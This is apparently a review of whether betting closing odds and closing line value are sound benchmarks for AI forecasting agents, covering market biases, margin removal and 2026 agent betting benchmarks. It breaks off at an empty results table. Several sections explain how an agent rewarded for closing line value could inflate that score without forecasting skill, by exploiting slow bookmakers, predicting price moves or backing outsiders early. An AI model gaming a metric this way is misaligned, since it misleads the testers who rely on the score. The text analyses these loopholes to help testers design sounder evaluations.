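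A second market on the same matches did not have this bias. In an Asian handicap bet, the bookmaker deducts goals from the stronger team before settling. If Manchester City have a handicap of 1.5 goals, a bet on them wins only if they win by two or more. Bets with about a 26% chance of winning lost 3.5% in this market, compared with 9.4% for home, draw and away bets. For bets with about a 48% chance, the losses were 4.1% and 6.1%. Hegarty and Whelan cite a similar contrast in American basketball and football, where the bias appears in bets on the winner but not in bets on the points margin.

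Elaad, Reade and Singleton (2019), however, found that the odds of 51 bookmakers on more than 16,000 English matches were generally unbiased. An error of two or three points is easy to miss in a sample of that size, so the larger studies that found a bias probably deserve more weight.

Football betting prices have been hard to beat on accuracy. Hubáček (2024), in *Sport prediction market modeling with portfolio optimization*, built a model that clearly outperformed nine earlier ones based on match scores, but it still trailed the bookmakers by a wide margin.

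### Other sports

In American football, the most common yardstick is the point spread, the number of points by which bettors expect the favourite to win. *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (Szalkowski and Nelson, 2012) compared closing spreads with results in 2,560 games. The average error was 0.009 points. Individual results varied around the spread with a standard deviation of 13.6 points, mostly because single games are unpredictable. Seven-point favourites won 69% of the time, close to the 70% the spread implied.

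*Is the Football Power Index a Good Bet?* compares betting odds with one model from ESPN and two from FiveThirtyEight, both media companies with large analytics departments. All three models were less accurate than the odds overall at picking winners, although the FiveThirtyEight models matched or beat the odds in their first two seasons, but not afterwards. These comparisons count only picked winners, which is a crude test.

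In *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook*, Simon tracked four bookmakers' odds on 3,681 major league baseball games. The forecasts were mostly reliable, but some simple betting strategies would have made a significant profit. *The profit-bias identity in sports betting* examined a separate sample of 1,139 games and found that the public bet heavily on favourites, but detected no matching distortion in the odds.

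Horse racing has the longest research record. *A Method for Winning at Lotteries* (2018) summarises that research as showing that pooled odds are broadly consistent with race results, but that the favourite-longshot bias persists.

### Why outsiders cost too much

The cause of the favourite-longshot bias matters to a tester because it suggests where the bias will be largest. According to *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), research has centred on two explanations. Bettors may overestimate small chances, or they may judge the chances correctly but accept a worse price because they value a small chance of a large payout.

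In a betting pool, either habit changes the odds directly. A bookmaker sets its own odds, so it must also have a reason to offer poor value on outsiders. Shin's method assumes one possible reason, which is that an insider's winning bet at long odds can cost the bookmaker a lot of money. According to *Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities* (2018), the bookmaker protects itself by shortening the odds on outsiders and lengthening those on favourites. Whelan, in *Research on Economics of Sports Betting*, is sceptical, and reports that in a realistic model even a tiny share of insiders makes the market collapse.

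*Market structure and prices in online betting markets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2026) offers an explanation for why bookmakers charge more on outsiders that needs neither insiders nor irrational bettors. Bettors disagree about the chances, and those who back outsiders react less to the odds. For example, cutting an outsider's odds by a tenth, from 10.0 to 9.0, raises the chance needed to break even from 10% to 11%, which will put off few people who like the outsider. The same cut to a favourite's odds, from 1.50 to 1.35, raises it from 67% to 74%. A bookmaker without much competition can therefore charge more on outsiders. Hegarty and Whelan test the theory on more than 150,000 European matches.

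This account fits the contrast with Asian handicaps, where bookmakers compete on low margins. The contrast doesn't rule out a psychological explanation, because the two markets also attract different customers. Either way, a tester should expect more bias in high-margin odds on the winner than in low-margin handicap odds.

### Opening and closing prices

The closing line should be the most accurate because it reflects the most news and informed bets. Szalkowski and Nelson describe a 2007 game in which the New York Jets opened as six-point favourites over the New England Patriots. By game day the Patriots were favourites by seven, and they won 38–14. Such large moves are rare. The spread moved by half a point or less in 1,548 of the 2,560 games, so the opening and closing lines were often nearly the same.

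Football offers some evidence that pre-match movement improves prices. Bruce compared 51,000 odds from two groups of bookmakers at nine points before 2,132 matches. Interaction between the groups passed information from well-informed bettors into market prices and made the market more efficient.

The American evidence is more mixed. In *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting*, Moskowitz (2021) studied a large set of contracts on basketball, American football, baseball and ice hockey. He found that part of the price movement between opening and closing was momentum, as bettors overreacted to past performance. An earlier version of the paper, which covers more than 100,000 contracts, reports that game results then completely reversed this movement. Betting against it wasn't profitable after costs, so the error persisted, and closing prices could have been more accurate even though bettors couldn't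 profit from the error. Simon likewise found that baseball forecasts didn't always improve as the game approached.

Final odds in pooled horse betting may not fully reflect what well-informed bettors know, because these bettors prefer to wait until the last minutes, when others have no time to react. *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?* (2025) compared horses with similar final odds and found higher returns on those whose odds had fallen late. At typical odds, returns differed about 14 times as much with a 10% move in the last five minutes as with a 10% difference in final odds. A model given the late odds movement can therefore beat the final price without any data on the horses themselves.

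A closing line isn't guaranteed to be accurate, but that doesn't make the opening line a better choice. A tester should check both against past results from the sport in question.

### Which bookmaker to use

Hegarty and Whelan divide online bookmakers into "soft" and "sharp" firms. Soft bookmakers charge high margins, spend heavily on marketing and restrict customers who win. Sharp bookmakers, such as Pinnacle, charge low margins, accept bets from professionals and use those bets to adjust their odds. Some sharp bookmakers also sell forecasts to soft ones.

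Sharp odds may be only slightly more accurate than other odds. When Goto and colleagues converted five bookmakers' odds to probabilities by the power method, the log losses differed by at most about 0.0012. They also found no significant relationship between a bookmaker's margin in a season and its accuracy.

Averaging several bookmakers' odds is usually safer than relying on one bookmaker's. Elaad and colleagues found that individual bookmakers didn't make full use of the information in their competitors' odds. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a benchmark for language models, built such an average for each of the 104 matches at the 2026 World Cup. It used the last odds available at least one second before kick-off from 15 to 25 European bookmakers, and removed the margin. It also saved and fingerprinted the raw data so that any later change could be detected.

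### Claims to have beaten the market

Most published claims of profitable betting provide little evidence about the accuracy of an average closing price, so they do little to undermine its use as a yardstick. Some of the claims are also flawed when re-examined.

Kaunitz and colleagues treated the bookmakers' average odds as accurate and looked for single firms offering much more, rather than trying to forecast better than the bookmakers. If the average was 2.00, for instance, they would bet at anything above 2.22. On ten years of closing odds, following this rule would have meant 56,435 bets and a return of 3.5%, whereas random bets at the best available odds lost 3.3%. The researchers had chosen the rule's threshold using those same data, but the rule also returned 9.9% in a simulation on later matches, using odds from one to five hours before kick-off.

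The researchers then bet real money. Over five months, 265 bets made a profit of $957.50, which they report as a return of 8.5% (it would be 7.2% if every stake were the full $50). The combined result of these bets and 407 practice bets had about a 1 in 11 probability of arising by chance. Bookmakers soon began to restrict the researchers' accounts, in one case to a maximum stake of $1.25, and the researchers stopped betting.

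Kaunitz and colleagues conclude that the market is inefficient, but their profits support using the average price as a yardstick, because their method could only work if that average was accurate. The same profits are evidence against relying on any one bookmaker's odds. The account restrictions help explain how odds that differ from the average persist, since bookmakers turn away the customers whose bets would correct them.

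Ramirez, Reade and Singleton reported in 2023 that bookmakers underrated women tennis players whose Wikipedia pages had received unusually many views the day before a match. Betting on this pattern at Bet365 returned up to 29%. Clegg and Cartlidge (2023), in *Not feeling the buzz*, reproduced the results exactly and then found that a single bet had produced most of the profit. The data listed odds of 5.50 on Polona Hercog to beat Misaki Doi, though the best odds recorded anywhere were 2.10 and the average was 1.85. The wrong price made the bet look extremely favorable, so the staking formula put 39% of the bankroll on it. Without that bet, the two leading strategies went from gains of 17% and 29% to losses of 7% and 6%.

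One strategy that bet only on matches between evenly matched players still returned 12% on 262 bets, but it made no further profit between February 2020 and August 2023. Neither page views nor rankings predicted the errors in the average odds over that period. This is some of the better evidence that tennis prices are hard to improve on.

A single wrong price affects log loss much less than it affects betting returns, but it can still matter in a small sample. The Hercog error would have made Bet365's average log loss, calculated from implied probabilities, about 0.0004 worse over the 2,578 matches in the test. Over 300 matches, it would have been nearly 0.004 worse, a difference large enough to be mistaken for real skill. A tester can catch most such errors by comparing each price with the average of other bookmakers' prices.

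Szalkowski and Nelson report that bets on NFL home underdogs from 2002 to 2011 would have won 53.5% of the time, just above the 52.4% needed to break even. But their season-by-season results show 409 wins and 396 losses, or 50.8%. The 53.5% figure matches the result for the 28 games that had no favourite, so it was probably reported by mistake.

Hubáček's work shows that a model can be less accurate than the market and still make money. Suppose a team has a 60% chance of winning, the price implies 50% and the model forecasts 90%. The model is off by 30 percentage points and the market by only 10. But backing the team at fair odds of 2.00 still earns 20% on average, because the model is right that the team's chance is higher than the price implies. A bettor can also choose when to bet, whereas a bookmaker must quote a price on every match.

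A bettor's profit depends on the model's errors differing from the market's. In one set of simulations without a margin, Hubáček kept the model slightly less accurate than the market and varied only the correlation between their forecasts. The bettor lost 2% when the correlation was 0.95 and gained 12% when it was 0.85.

Hubáček trained models on American basketball with a penalty for agreeing too closely with the bookmaker. Over 9,093 games, one version picked 67% of winners, compared with 69% for the bookmakers, and returned 1.7%. That return depended on a staking plan that weighed expected gains against risk. With equal stakes, every version lost money. Because he tried many versions on the same seasons, the best returns are probably overstated.

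Even if the basketball profits are doubtful, a model that trails the price may still contain information that the price lacks. In the example above, a blend of three parts price and one part model gives exactly 60%, the true chance. A model with a negative lead is therefore a worse forecaster than the price when used alone, but it may still be useful.

### Recalibrating the price

A model could exploit a known bias in the odds to score better than the price without learning anything about sport. For example, it could copy the odds and slightly raise the favourites' probabilities. Correcting the bias before using the price as a reference prevents this.

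Goto and colleagues recalibrate by raising each implied probability to an exponent, then dividing by the sum so that the results add up to one. An exponent of 1 gives the proportional method, and a higher exponent moves probability from outsiders to favourites. Recalibration learns one exponent from past results, whereas the power method finds a new one for every match from the odds alone. The best values ranged from 1.06 at Pinnacle to 1.15 at Interwetten. For a match with odds of 1.50, 4.50 and 7.00, these exponents give the following probabilities.

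| Exponent | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional) | 64.6% | 21.5% | 13.8% |
| 1.06 (Pinnacle) | 66.3% | 20.7% | 13.0% |
| 1.15 (Interwetten) | 68.8% | 19.5% | 11.7% |

If the last row is right, a model that only applied this exponent would beat the proportional price by about 0.004 in log loss on such a match and tie the recalibrated price. The gain is smaller in evenly matched games, but it can still be as large as the lead a tester hopes to measure.

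The tester should fit the exponent on earlier seasons, separately for each bookmaker or average, and fix it before the test begins. Fitting it on the test matches would adjust the prices using results that were not known when the odds closed. A single exponent tends to underrate draws, as the power and Shin methods often do, so Goto and colleagues suggest using a separate exponent for draws.

### Which closing lines are good enough

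Closing lines can serve as a yardstick despite their errors if the tester knows roughly how large the errors are and they are small compared with a model's lead. In football, using a different bookmaker or another common method of removing the margin can change the log loss by about 0.001. A lead of 0.001 is therefore too small to interpret, while a lead of 0.005 over a recalibrated average is too large for those choices to explain, though it could still be luck.

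The evidence supports some lines much more strongly than others.

| Closing line | Main known weakness | Use as a yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Asian handicaps in the main European football leagues | Average returns differ with the refund rules | Good |
| Home, draw or away in the same leagues | Favourite-longshot bias | Good after recalibration |
| NFL point spreads | Some overreaction before the close | Good |
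| Winner of a baseball game | Price doesn't always improve before the start | Good for larger leads |
| Winner of a women's tennis match | Wrong prices in public data | Good if averaged and cleaned |
| Pooled bets on horses | Favourite-longshot bias and late informed money | Only after correction, and for large leads |
| Football bets during play | Large losses on outsiders late in the match | Poor |

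The Asian handicap market comes closest to a ready-made yardstick. Whelan reports that its odds correctly predicted how far home advantage would shrink when teams played in empty stadiums during the COVID-19 pandemic, a situation with almost no precedent. The odds aren't perfect, though, because *Returns on Complex Bets* (Whelan and Hegarty, 2024) found that bets with a possible full refund gave better value than bets with none. Handicaps ending in half a goal are the simplest to use, since they never produce a refund and the two odds convert directly into probabilities. The agent must then forecast the chance of beating the handicap, not just of winning.

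Whelan found that prices on the betting exchange Betfair behaved much as theory predicts before kick-off and early in the match, but that bets on outsiders made large, systematic losses later on.

Hegarty and Whelan studied 22 leagues, reaching down to the fifth tier of English football and the fourth tier of Scottish football, and Kaunitz and colleagues covered 818 leagues, but both studies mainly report results for all their matches together. Accurate odds on thousands of well-studied matches could hide inaccurate odds in a small league. Before using such a league, a tester should check whether its closing odds were well calibrated over several past seasons and whether a simple model already beats them.

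## Closing line value: what it measures and what it misses

The third premise is that beating the price shows forecasting skill. Bettors usually test for this skill with closing line value (CLV). CLV is convenient for testing AI agents because it is available as soon as the event starts and can seem conclusive after a few dozen bets. However, an agent can raise its CLV in several ways that require no knowledge of the sport.

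### Two ways to calculate it

Raw CLV uses the closing odds exactly as the bookmaker quotes them:

raw CLV = (odds taken ÷ closing odds) − 1

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) uses this version in a study of bookmakers' customers. Fair CLV removes the bookmaker's margin from the closing odds first:

fair CLV = (odds taken × fair closing probability) − 1

The SharpAPI betting-data service's documentation page *Closing Line Value (CLV)* gives this second formula. Matter of Stats' *Do You Have Closing Line Value* explains the same idea in words, saying that a bet has positive CLV if it would make money on average, assuming the closing price is accurate.

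Suppose a bettor backs a tennis player at 2.00, and the match closes at 1.91 on both players. The raw CLV is 2.00 ÷ 1.91 − 1 = 4.7%, which is exactly the bookmaker's margin. The fair closing probability is 50%, so the fair CLV is 2.00 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, and the bettor should expect to break even. If the tester removes the margin by the proportional method, fair CLV is positive only when raw CLV is larger than the margin.

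Raw CLV also changes when the bookmaker changes its margin. If the odds on two equal players go from 1.87 each to 1.91 each, every early bet has a raw CLV of −2.1%, even though each player's implied chance of winning, with the margin removed, is still 50%.

Fair CLV measures expected profit, which isn't quite the same as skill. Suppose a bettor backs one of two equally priced players at 1.91, and that player's fair probability rises to 52% by the close. The fair CLV is −0.7% because the bettor paid the margin, even though the market moved towards the bettor's opinion. A tester who cares about forecasts rather than profit can remove the margin from both prices and record a move from 50% to 52%.

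### Why CLV gives a verdict sooner than profit

A £1 bet at odds of 2.00 either wins or loses £1, so its profit has a standard deviation of about £1. A bettor with a 2% edge has an expected profit of 2p per bet. After *n* independent bets, the average profit has a standard error of about £1/√*n*. An average profit of 2p is 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance, after (1.96 × 1 ÷ 0.02)² bets, or about 9,600.

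CLV varies much less from bet to bet. If its standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the same calculation gives (1.96 × 0.05 ÷ 0.02)², or about 24 bets.

The 5 points are an assumption. In *Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl*, Buchdahl puts the figure at about 10 points, which raises the requirement from 24 bets to 96. For a 5% edge, he suggests that CLV might need as few as 50 bets and profit several thousand. The formula gives lower minimums of about 15 and 1,500, but a bettor with exactly the assumed edge would pass the threshold only about half the time at those sizes, so Buchdahl's larger numbers are sensible. Data Golf, a golf statistics site, warns that returns can differ from expectation by 2–3% by chance even after 10,000 bets.

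The bets must also be independent. If an agent backs a team in ten markets and the opposing goalkeeper is then injured, all ten bets gain CLV from the same piece of luck. Twenty-four bets correlated like this provide much less evidence than 24 independent ones.

The saving comes from replacing the result of each bet with the market's estimate of it. Let *o* be the odds taken, *q* the fair closing probability, and *y* the result, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The profit on a £1 bet splits into two parts:

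*oy* − 1 = (*oq* − 1) + *o*(*y* − *q*)

The first part is the fair CLV. If the closing line is right, the second part is luck, which averages zero and only adds noise. CLV leaves out the second part, which is why so few bets are enough.

If the closing line is wrong, the second part is no longer just luck. Suppose an agent bets at 2.00 and the closing probability of 51% is one percentage point too high. The agent's fair CLV is 2%, but its expected profit is zero. Collecting more bets doesn't help, because the average CLV will just converge on 2%. The error can be detected only from the results of the bets, and that takes the thousands of bets that CLV was supposed to make unnecessary.

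Long records of bets give some idea of how well the assumption holds. Buchdahl reports that nearly 20,000 bets returned 3.4%, compared with the 4.0% expected from Pinnacle's odds. His article appears on the site of a company that sells alerts about Pinnacle's odds. The blog post *A view from the Pinnacle* simulates bets on 22 European football leagues, placed at other bookmakers whenever their odds beat Pinnacle's fair price. The 23,418 simulated bets since the 2019/20 season returned 3.5%, compared with the 4.3% expected from Pinnacle's closing odds.

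The recent bets in that record have done worse, with 6,806 bets since 2023/24 returning 1.9% instead of the expected 4.2%. The blogger suggests that Pinnacle's closing odds may have become less reliable, perhaps because people betting on price differences between bookmakers push them the wrong way. The blogger also mentions luck, which could easily explain the whole shortfall. At average odds of about 3.00, the standard error on 6,806 bets would be 1.7 points, so a shortfall of 2.3 points is unremarkable, especially as the blogger chose the starting season after seeing the returns dip.

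### Whelan's test on basketball

Many betting guides promise that anyone with positive closing line value (CLV) will win in the long run. Whelan tested this claim in *The Truth about Closing Line Value*, using bets on the winner of 3,670 NBA basketball games from 2022/23 to 2024/25. He collected licensed American bookmakers' odds at six times, from a day before each game to ten minutes before it, with 34,944 quotes at each time. The closing line was the median of the bookmakers' final quotes.

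Whelan calculated the raw CLV of every quote, sorted the quotes into ten equal groups from lowest to highest, and calculated a bettor's profit in each. About half the quotes had positive CLV, and they did better than the others. But three of the five groups with positive CLV made no profit. The ninth group had an average CLV of 5% and a profit of 0.2%. Only the top group made a substantial profit, of 11.4%.

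The bookmaker's margin explains this. Bettors in this market lose about 4.5% of their stakes on average, so £1 staked at the closing odds returns about 95.5p. Odds 5% better should return 1.05 × 95.5p, or 100.3p, a profit of 0.3%. The ninth group earned almost exactly that.

Defenders of CLV reply that they always meant beating the close by more than the bookmaker's margin, or vig. Whelan quotes a well-known professional bettor, Spanky, who said on a 2021 podcast, "You gotta beat it enough to overcome the bookmaker's vig." Whelan accepts the point but thinks it is too important to treat as a minor caveat, because the margin turns most bets with positive CLV into losing ones.

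The reply is correct, and it amounts to recommending fair CLV over raw CLV. Whelan's results are evidence against raw CLV and favor fair CLV, which would have predicted the ninth group's profit. They don't prove that the closing line was right, though, because all the quotes concern the same 3,670 games. Even if every game supplied a bet to the ninth group, the standard error of its profit would be about 1.7 percentage points.

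Bettors also couldn't have set out to earn the top group's 11.4% return, because Whelan sorted the quotes by how the odds moved afterwards. Among quotes from a full day before the game, the best group gained 16% and the worst lost 25%. Someone who bets early without special knowledge will have bets in all ten groups and lose about 4.5% overall.

An agent whose bets consistently fall in the top group is therefore doing something that ordinary bettors can't, though not necessarily forecasting basketball. Whelan compared each bookmaker's quote with a median across bookmakers, so a quote could reach the top group only because one firm's odds differed from other firms' odds.

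### Picking off outdated quotes

An agent rewarded for CLV may learn to exploit bookmakers that are slow to update their odds. *New Entry and Strategic Group Emergence in the soccer betting market* tracked two bookmakers' odds on every match in six major European leagues during the 2012/13 season. SBOBet, a sharp bookmaker, changed its odds far more often than Ladbrokes, a soft one. Changes at SBOBet predicted later changes at Ladbrokes, but not the reverse. SBOBet's odds a day before the match also helped to predict Ladbrokes' closing odds. An agent could therefore gain CLV at Ladbrokes by following SBOBet's odds, without forecasting the matches itself.

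In Buchdahl's data, 952 bets at other bookmakers had odds that looked too generous compared with Pinnacle's. In 756 of them, the other bookmaker later shortened its odds or left them unchanged, and the average shortening was 3.94%. Buchdahl calculated that 65 bets would have been enough to rule out chance. Ruling out chance doesn't establish forecasting skill, because the method contains no forecast of its own.

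Fair CLV doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a fast bookmaker offers 1.95 on each of two players, while a slow one still offers 2.10 on the first. The fast bookmaker's odds don't change again, and the slow one closes at 1.91 on each. The CLV of an agent that takes the 2.10 depends on which prices the tester uses.

| Opening price | Closing price | CLV |
|---|---|---|
| 2.10 (slow bookmaker) | 1.91 quoted by the slow bookmaker | 9.9% |
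| 2.10 (slow bookmaker) | Fair 50% from the fast bookmaker | 5.0% |
| 1.95 (fast bookmaker) | Fair 50% from the fast bookmaker | −2.5% |

The 5.0% is a real expected profit for a gambler, but a test of forecasting skill should use the last row, where both prices come from the same fast market and the first is taken when the agent records its forecast. The agent then gains only if that market later moves in the agent's favor.

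This rule also stops an agent from gaining CLV simply by taking the best price among many bookmakers. Kaunitz and colleagues simulated random football bets at the best odds offered by any of 32 bookmakers between five hours and one hour before kick-off. The bets returned 0.2% on average, so choosing the best price was enough to cancel the bookmakers' margin without any skill in picking teams.

Testers who want to judge the bets themselves, for example because the agent really is betting, should count only odds that the agent could have obtained. When Kaunitz and colleagues checked the prices on their own dashboard, about 30% had already changed at the bookmaker's site. Their strategy still made a profit in a simulation that dropped 30% of the bets at random. But the most generous odds probably disappear first, so random deletion is likely to overstate the strategy's profit.

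Account restrictions can also prevent a bettor from getting the displayed odds. Data from bookmakers in Massachusetts confirmed that players who consistently beat the closing line are more likely to have their maximum stakes cut. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission found that only 0.64% of accounts had reduced limits in December 2024, but about 70% of those could stake less than a quarter of the normal maximum. The best evidence that odds were obtainable is a receipt showing that the bookmaker accepted a meaningful stake at those odds.

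A tester without receipts should at least discard prices far from other bookmakers' quotes. The mistaken price of 5.50 on Polona Hercog, whose average odds were 1.85, would have counted as a raw CLV of 197% if the match had closed at that average. In a sample of 24 bets, that error would raise the average CLV by about 8 percentage points.

CLV is also good at exposing odds that only look generous. SharpAPI flags odds that seem better than a reference bookmaker's fair price. In one week of October 2026, its picks at Matchbook looked 1.3% better than fair when it flagged them. Against the closing price, the 7,585 picks with a recorded close were 1.4% worse than fair. The choice of reference bookmaker may explain some of the reversal. The sample mixed several, and SharpAPI warns that only comparisons with a well-informed bookmaker such as Pinnacle are meaningful, because the others tend to produce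 negative CLV.

### Predicting the price instead of the result

An agent can earn closing line value (CLV) by learning how bettors behave, even when the bet price and the closing price come from the same market. CLV rewards predicting price movements, and prices sometimes move without becoming more accurate.

Moskowitz found overreaction in the closing prices of American sports bets. Bets placed at the close did worse on teams whose price had risen since opening. If closing prices were right, the earlier movement would not predict returns on those bets. In basketball and American football, the results reversed about half of the average price movement, so if a team's price rose by 4% between opening and closing, only about 2% was justified.

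A CLV of 4% earned from typical movements would then represent about 2% in real value. An agent trained to maximise CLV could do worse than that, because it would look for the movements that are easiest to predict. Price movements caused by momentum are one candidate, and game results completely reverse them. An agent that bet early on teams in good form would gain CLV from other people's overreaction without forecasting the games any better.

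The effect is too small to cover the cost of betting, so momentum alone probably couldn't give an agent a positive fair CLV. But that limit does little to protect an automated research loop. If backing teams in form improved the average CLV from −4.0% to −3.5%, the loop would keep the change and search for similar ones.

Whelan's basketball data don't show this reversal. If half of every movement had been unjustified, the ninth group would have lost about 2% instead of gaining 0.2%. But the standard error is nearly as large as that difference, and Whelan's games are from a later period, so both studies can be right.

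Simon also found that successive changes in baseball odds tended to go in opposite directions, so an agent could earn CLV by betting against the latest move. This may be a sound bet, since the market had overreacted, but the agent needs only a list of recent prices to make it. For weekend day games, Simon found that the odds at the start were significantly less accurate than the odds 90 minutes earlier. An agent that agreed with the earlier price would lose CLV whenever the market moved away from that price.

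No version of CLV can distinguish an agent that predicts games from one that predicts prices, because every version treats the closing price as the truth. A tester could estimate from past seasons how much of a typical price movement is borne out by results, and reduce the agent's CLV to match, which with Moskowitz's figures would mean halving it. But that is an average over all movements, and a loop rewarded for CLV would drift towards the ones that are not borne out at all. The tester therefore has to score the agent's forecasts against the results too, where an agent that only predicts prices will be no more accurate than the closing price, despite its good CLV.

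### Backing outsiders early

According to Whelan, the easiest way to get CLV in college basketball is to bet early on big outsiders, because their odds tend to shorten before the game. But the closing odds on these teams are so poor that even a large CLV doesn't make the bets profitable.

Suppose an agent backs an outsider at 5.00, and the game closes at 4.50 for the outsider and 1.20 for the favourite. Whether the agent beat the closing price, once the bookmaker's margin is removed, depends on the method used to remove it.

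| Version of CLV | Closing probability | CLV |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Fair, proportional method | 21.1% | 5.3% |
| Fair, Shin's method | 19.4% | −2.8% |
| Fair, power method | 18.5% | −7.5% |

If the market has a favourite-longshot bias, the outsider's true chance is probably closer to the figures in the last two rows. An agent rewarded for raw or proportional CLV would then learn to back outsiders early and lose money. Fair CLV based on a recalibrated closing price removes this incentive, but applying a correction from another sport can do harm. For example, Whelan finds no favourite-longshot bias in NBA odds on the winner, so the power method would unfairly penalise outsiders there.

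Outsiders also make the average CLV less stable. If the fair probability rises from 50% to 51%, a bet placed at fair odds gains 2% of CLV, but a rise from 10% to 11% gains it 10%. A few price moves on outsiders can therefore largely determine the average, and the spread of CLV across bets may be far above the 5 points assumed in the estimate of 24 bets. Measuring the movement in percentage points of probability avoids giving outsiders this extra weight.

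### When the model is right and the closing line is wrong

CLV is least useful for the kind of model an agent's developers would most like to find, one whose forecasts draw on information that market prices don't reflect. For example, two matches might each start with both teams at odds of 2.00, with no bookmaker margin.

| | Closing probability | True probability | Fair CLV | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
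| Match A, home team | 54% | 50% | 8% | 0% |
| Match B, home team | 50% | 54% | 0% | 8% |

Closing line value (CLV) can rank an agent that predicts price movements far above one that predicts match results, even when the first agent has found no bets worth making. An agent that knew the closing price in advance would get the best possible CLV score, and a model that is more accurate than the closing price can only score worse.

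Buchdahl concedes that bettors with original models may show no CLV at first, because bookmakers such as Pinnacle don't yet know that their bets are worth following. As they bet more and the bookmaker takes notice, the odds may start to move towards their forecasts. CLV therefore depends partly on whether the model's information reaches other people. An agent that only logs its forecasts has no effect on the odds, so it could have a lower CLV than a professional gambler who makes identical forecasts and bets large stakes on them.

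Pooled betting is an extreme case, because nobody can lock in an early price. *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?* studied Japanese races in which the operator keeps 20% of the pool and pays every winning bet at the final odds. If a horse attracts a share *s* of the money, its odds are 0.8/*s*. Taking *s* as the fair closing probability, the fair CLV is (0.8/*s*) × *s* − 1, or −20%, for every bet. CLV therefore cannot distinguish skilled bettors from unskilled ones, however different their results.

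A tester can still use CLV for quick feedback, such as noticing within weeks that a model has stopped anticipating the market. But a positive CLV doesn't outweigh losses over a large sample. Whelan describes online forums encouraging bettors who have lost for six months to continue because their CLV is positive. That may be reasonable advice if their fair CLV is positive too, but not if they are still losing after 10,000 bets. SharpAPI likewise advises users to treat a losing record over a large sample as a sign that CLV isn't turning into profit.

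If an agent has no closing line value but its forecasts have been more accurate than the closing price, it may have found something the market missed, or it may have been lucky. Only more results can show which.

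## Agents that build models and are judged against closing odds

Once the results are known, a tester can judge a finished model by how much lower its log loss is than the closing price's, or by the return from using it to bet at the closing odds. In an idealised market the two measures are equal. A bookmaker's margin and careless staking make them differ, and both did so in 2026 benchmarks that had AI agents build betting models.

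### How a lead becomes a profit

Suppose a bettor splits the whole bankroll across the possible results of a match, in proportion to the model's probabilities, at fair odds with no margin. If the market gives a result the probability *q*, a winning bet on it returns 1/*q* per pound staked. If the model gives the same result the probability *p*, the bettor has put a share *p* of the bankroll on it. When that result happens, the bankroll changes by a factor of *p*/*q*, and its logarithm grows by

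ln *p* − ln *q* = (−ln *q*) − (−ln *p*)

The right-hand side is the price's log loss minus the model's, which is the model's lead on that match. For example, if the price implies that a tennis player has a 50% chance of winning and the model predicts 60%, the bettor puts £60 of a £100 bankroll on that player and £40 on the opponent, both at 2.00. If the player wins, the bankroll grows to £120, and its log growth is ln 1.2, or 0.18. The log loss is 0.69 for the price and 0.51 for the model, so the difference is also 0.18.

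To get the expected growth, weight each result by its true probability *t* and add up:

Σ *t* ln(*p*/*q*) = Σ *t* ln(*t*/*q*) − Σ *t* ln(*t*/*p*)

Grady and colleagues give the same identity. Each sum on the right is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a forecast is from the true probabilities and is zero only when the two match. Expected growth is therefore the market's divergence minus the model's. In the tennis example, expected growth depends on the player's true chance as follows.

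| True chance | Market's divergence (price 50%) | Model's divergence (forecast 60%) | Expected log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.020 | −0.020 |
| 55% | 0.005 | 0.005 | About 0 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 0 | +0.020 |

A lead as small as 0.005 would compound to 6.7 times the starting bankroll over the 380 matches of a Premier League season, if someone could bet on the matches one at a time at fair odds.

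*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) evaluates forecasts that change over time, such as win probabilities during a game, by having models bet against one another and scoring each by the growth of its bankroll. The bankrolls act like Bayesian credibilities, because the model that gave more probability to what happened ends up with more of the money. In Beuoy's simulations, this method was generally better than average log loss or Brier score at telling a correct model from an incorrect one. For models that make one forecast per match, though, bankroll and log loss give the same ranking.

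### How the margin and the stakes break the link

Splitting a bankroll in proportion to the probabilities is a form of Kelly staking, named after John Kelly, who published the idea in 1956. If the probabilities are right, it gives the highest expected log growth. For a single bet at decimal odds *o*, the Kelly stake as a share of the bankroll is

(*op* − 1) ÷ (*o* − 1)

At odds of 2.00 and a 60% chance of winning, the stake is 20% of the bankroll. A £20 bet leaves £120 or £80, the same as betting £60 on one side and £40 on the other, because £40 on each side cancels out at fair odds.

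Now suppose the bookmaker offers 1.90 on each player, a margin of 5.3%. A bet then needs a 52.6% chance of winning to break even. If the model's 60% estimate is right, the Kelly stake falls to 15.6% and expected growth falls from 0.020 to 0.011. If the model correctly gives the player a 52% chance, it is still more accurate than the 50% price, but it has no bet worth making, so its return is zero, the same as for a model that copies the price.

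Staking too much can turn good forecasts into losses. A bettor with a correct 60% forecast at fair odds of 2.00 has slightly negative expected growth when staking 40% of the bankroll, and can expect the bankroll to shrink by about 3% per bet when staking 50%. Staking half the Kelly amount keeps about three quarters of the growth. William Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount to allow for errors in the probabilities.

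Of the four agents in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Claude had the best Brier score, by a very small margin, but the worst return. It bet against the market's favourite in 58% of its bets. Betting a flat $100 on the favourite in every match, which requires no forecasting, would have returned 10%, about as much as the most profitable agent made. Favourites did unusually well in that tournament, so the agents that backed them were partly lucky.

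### A season of football betting

KellyBench, which Grady and colleagues released in April 2026, takes an agent through the 120 matchdays of the 2023–24 Premier League season, one at a time. The agent sees the day's matches and closing odds, which include a margin of about 5.3%. It writes and runs its own forecasting code, then bets on the result or on whether there will be more than 2.5 goals. It then receives the results and new player statistics, and can revise its model before the next matchday.

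The agent starts with match records going back to 1993 and player statistics from 2008 onwards. It aims to maximise the growth of its bankroll. Its reward each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, the quantity that Kelly staking maximises. It must place at least one bet per matchday, but the bet can be a penny.

Five models played the season five times each. All five lost money on average, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit.

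| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Log loss minus the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
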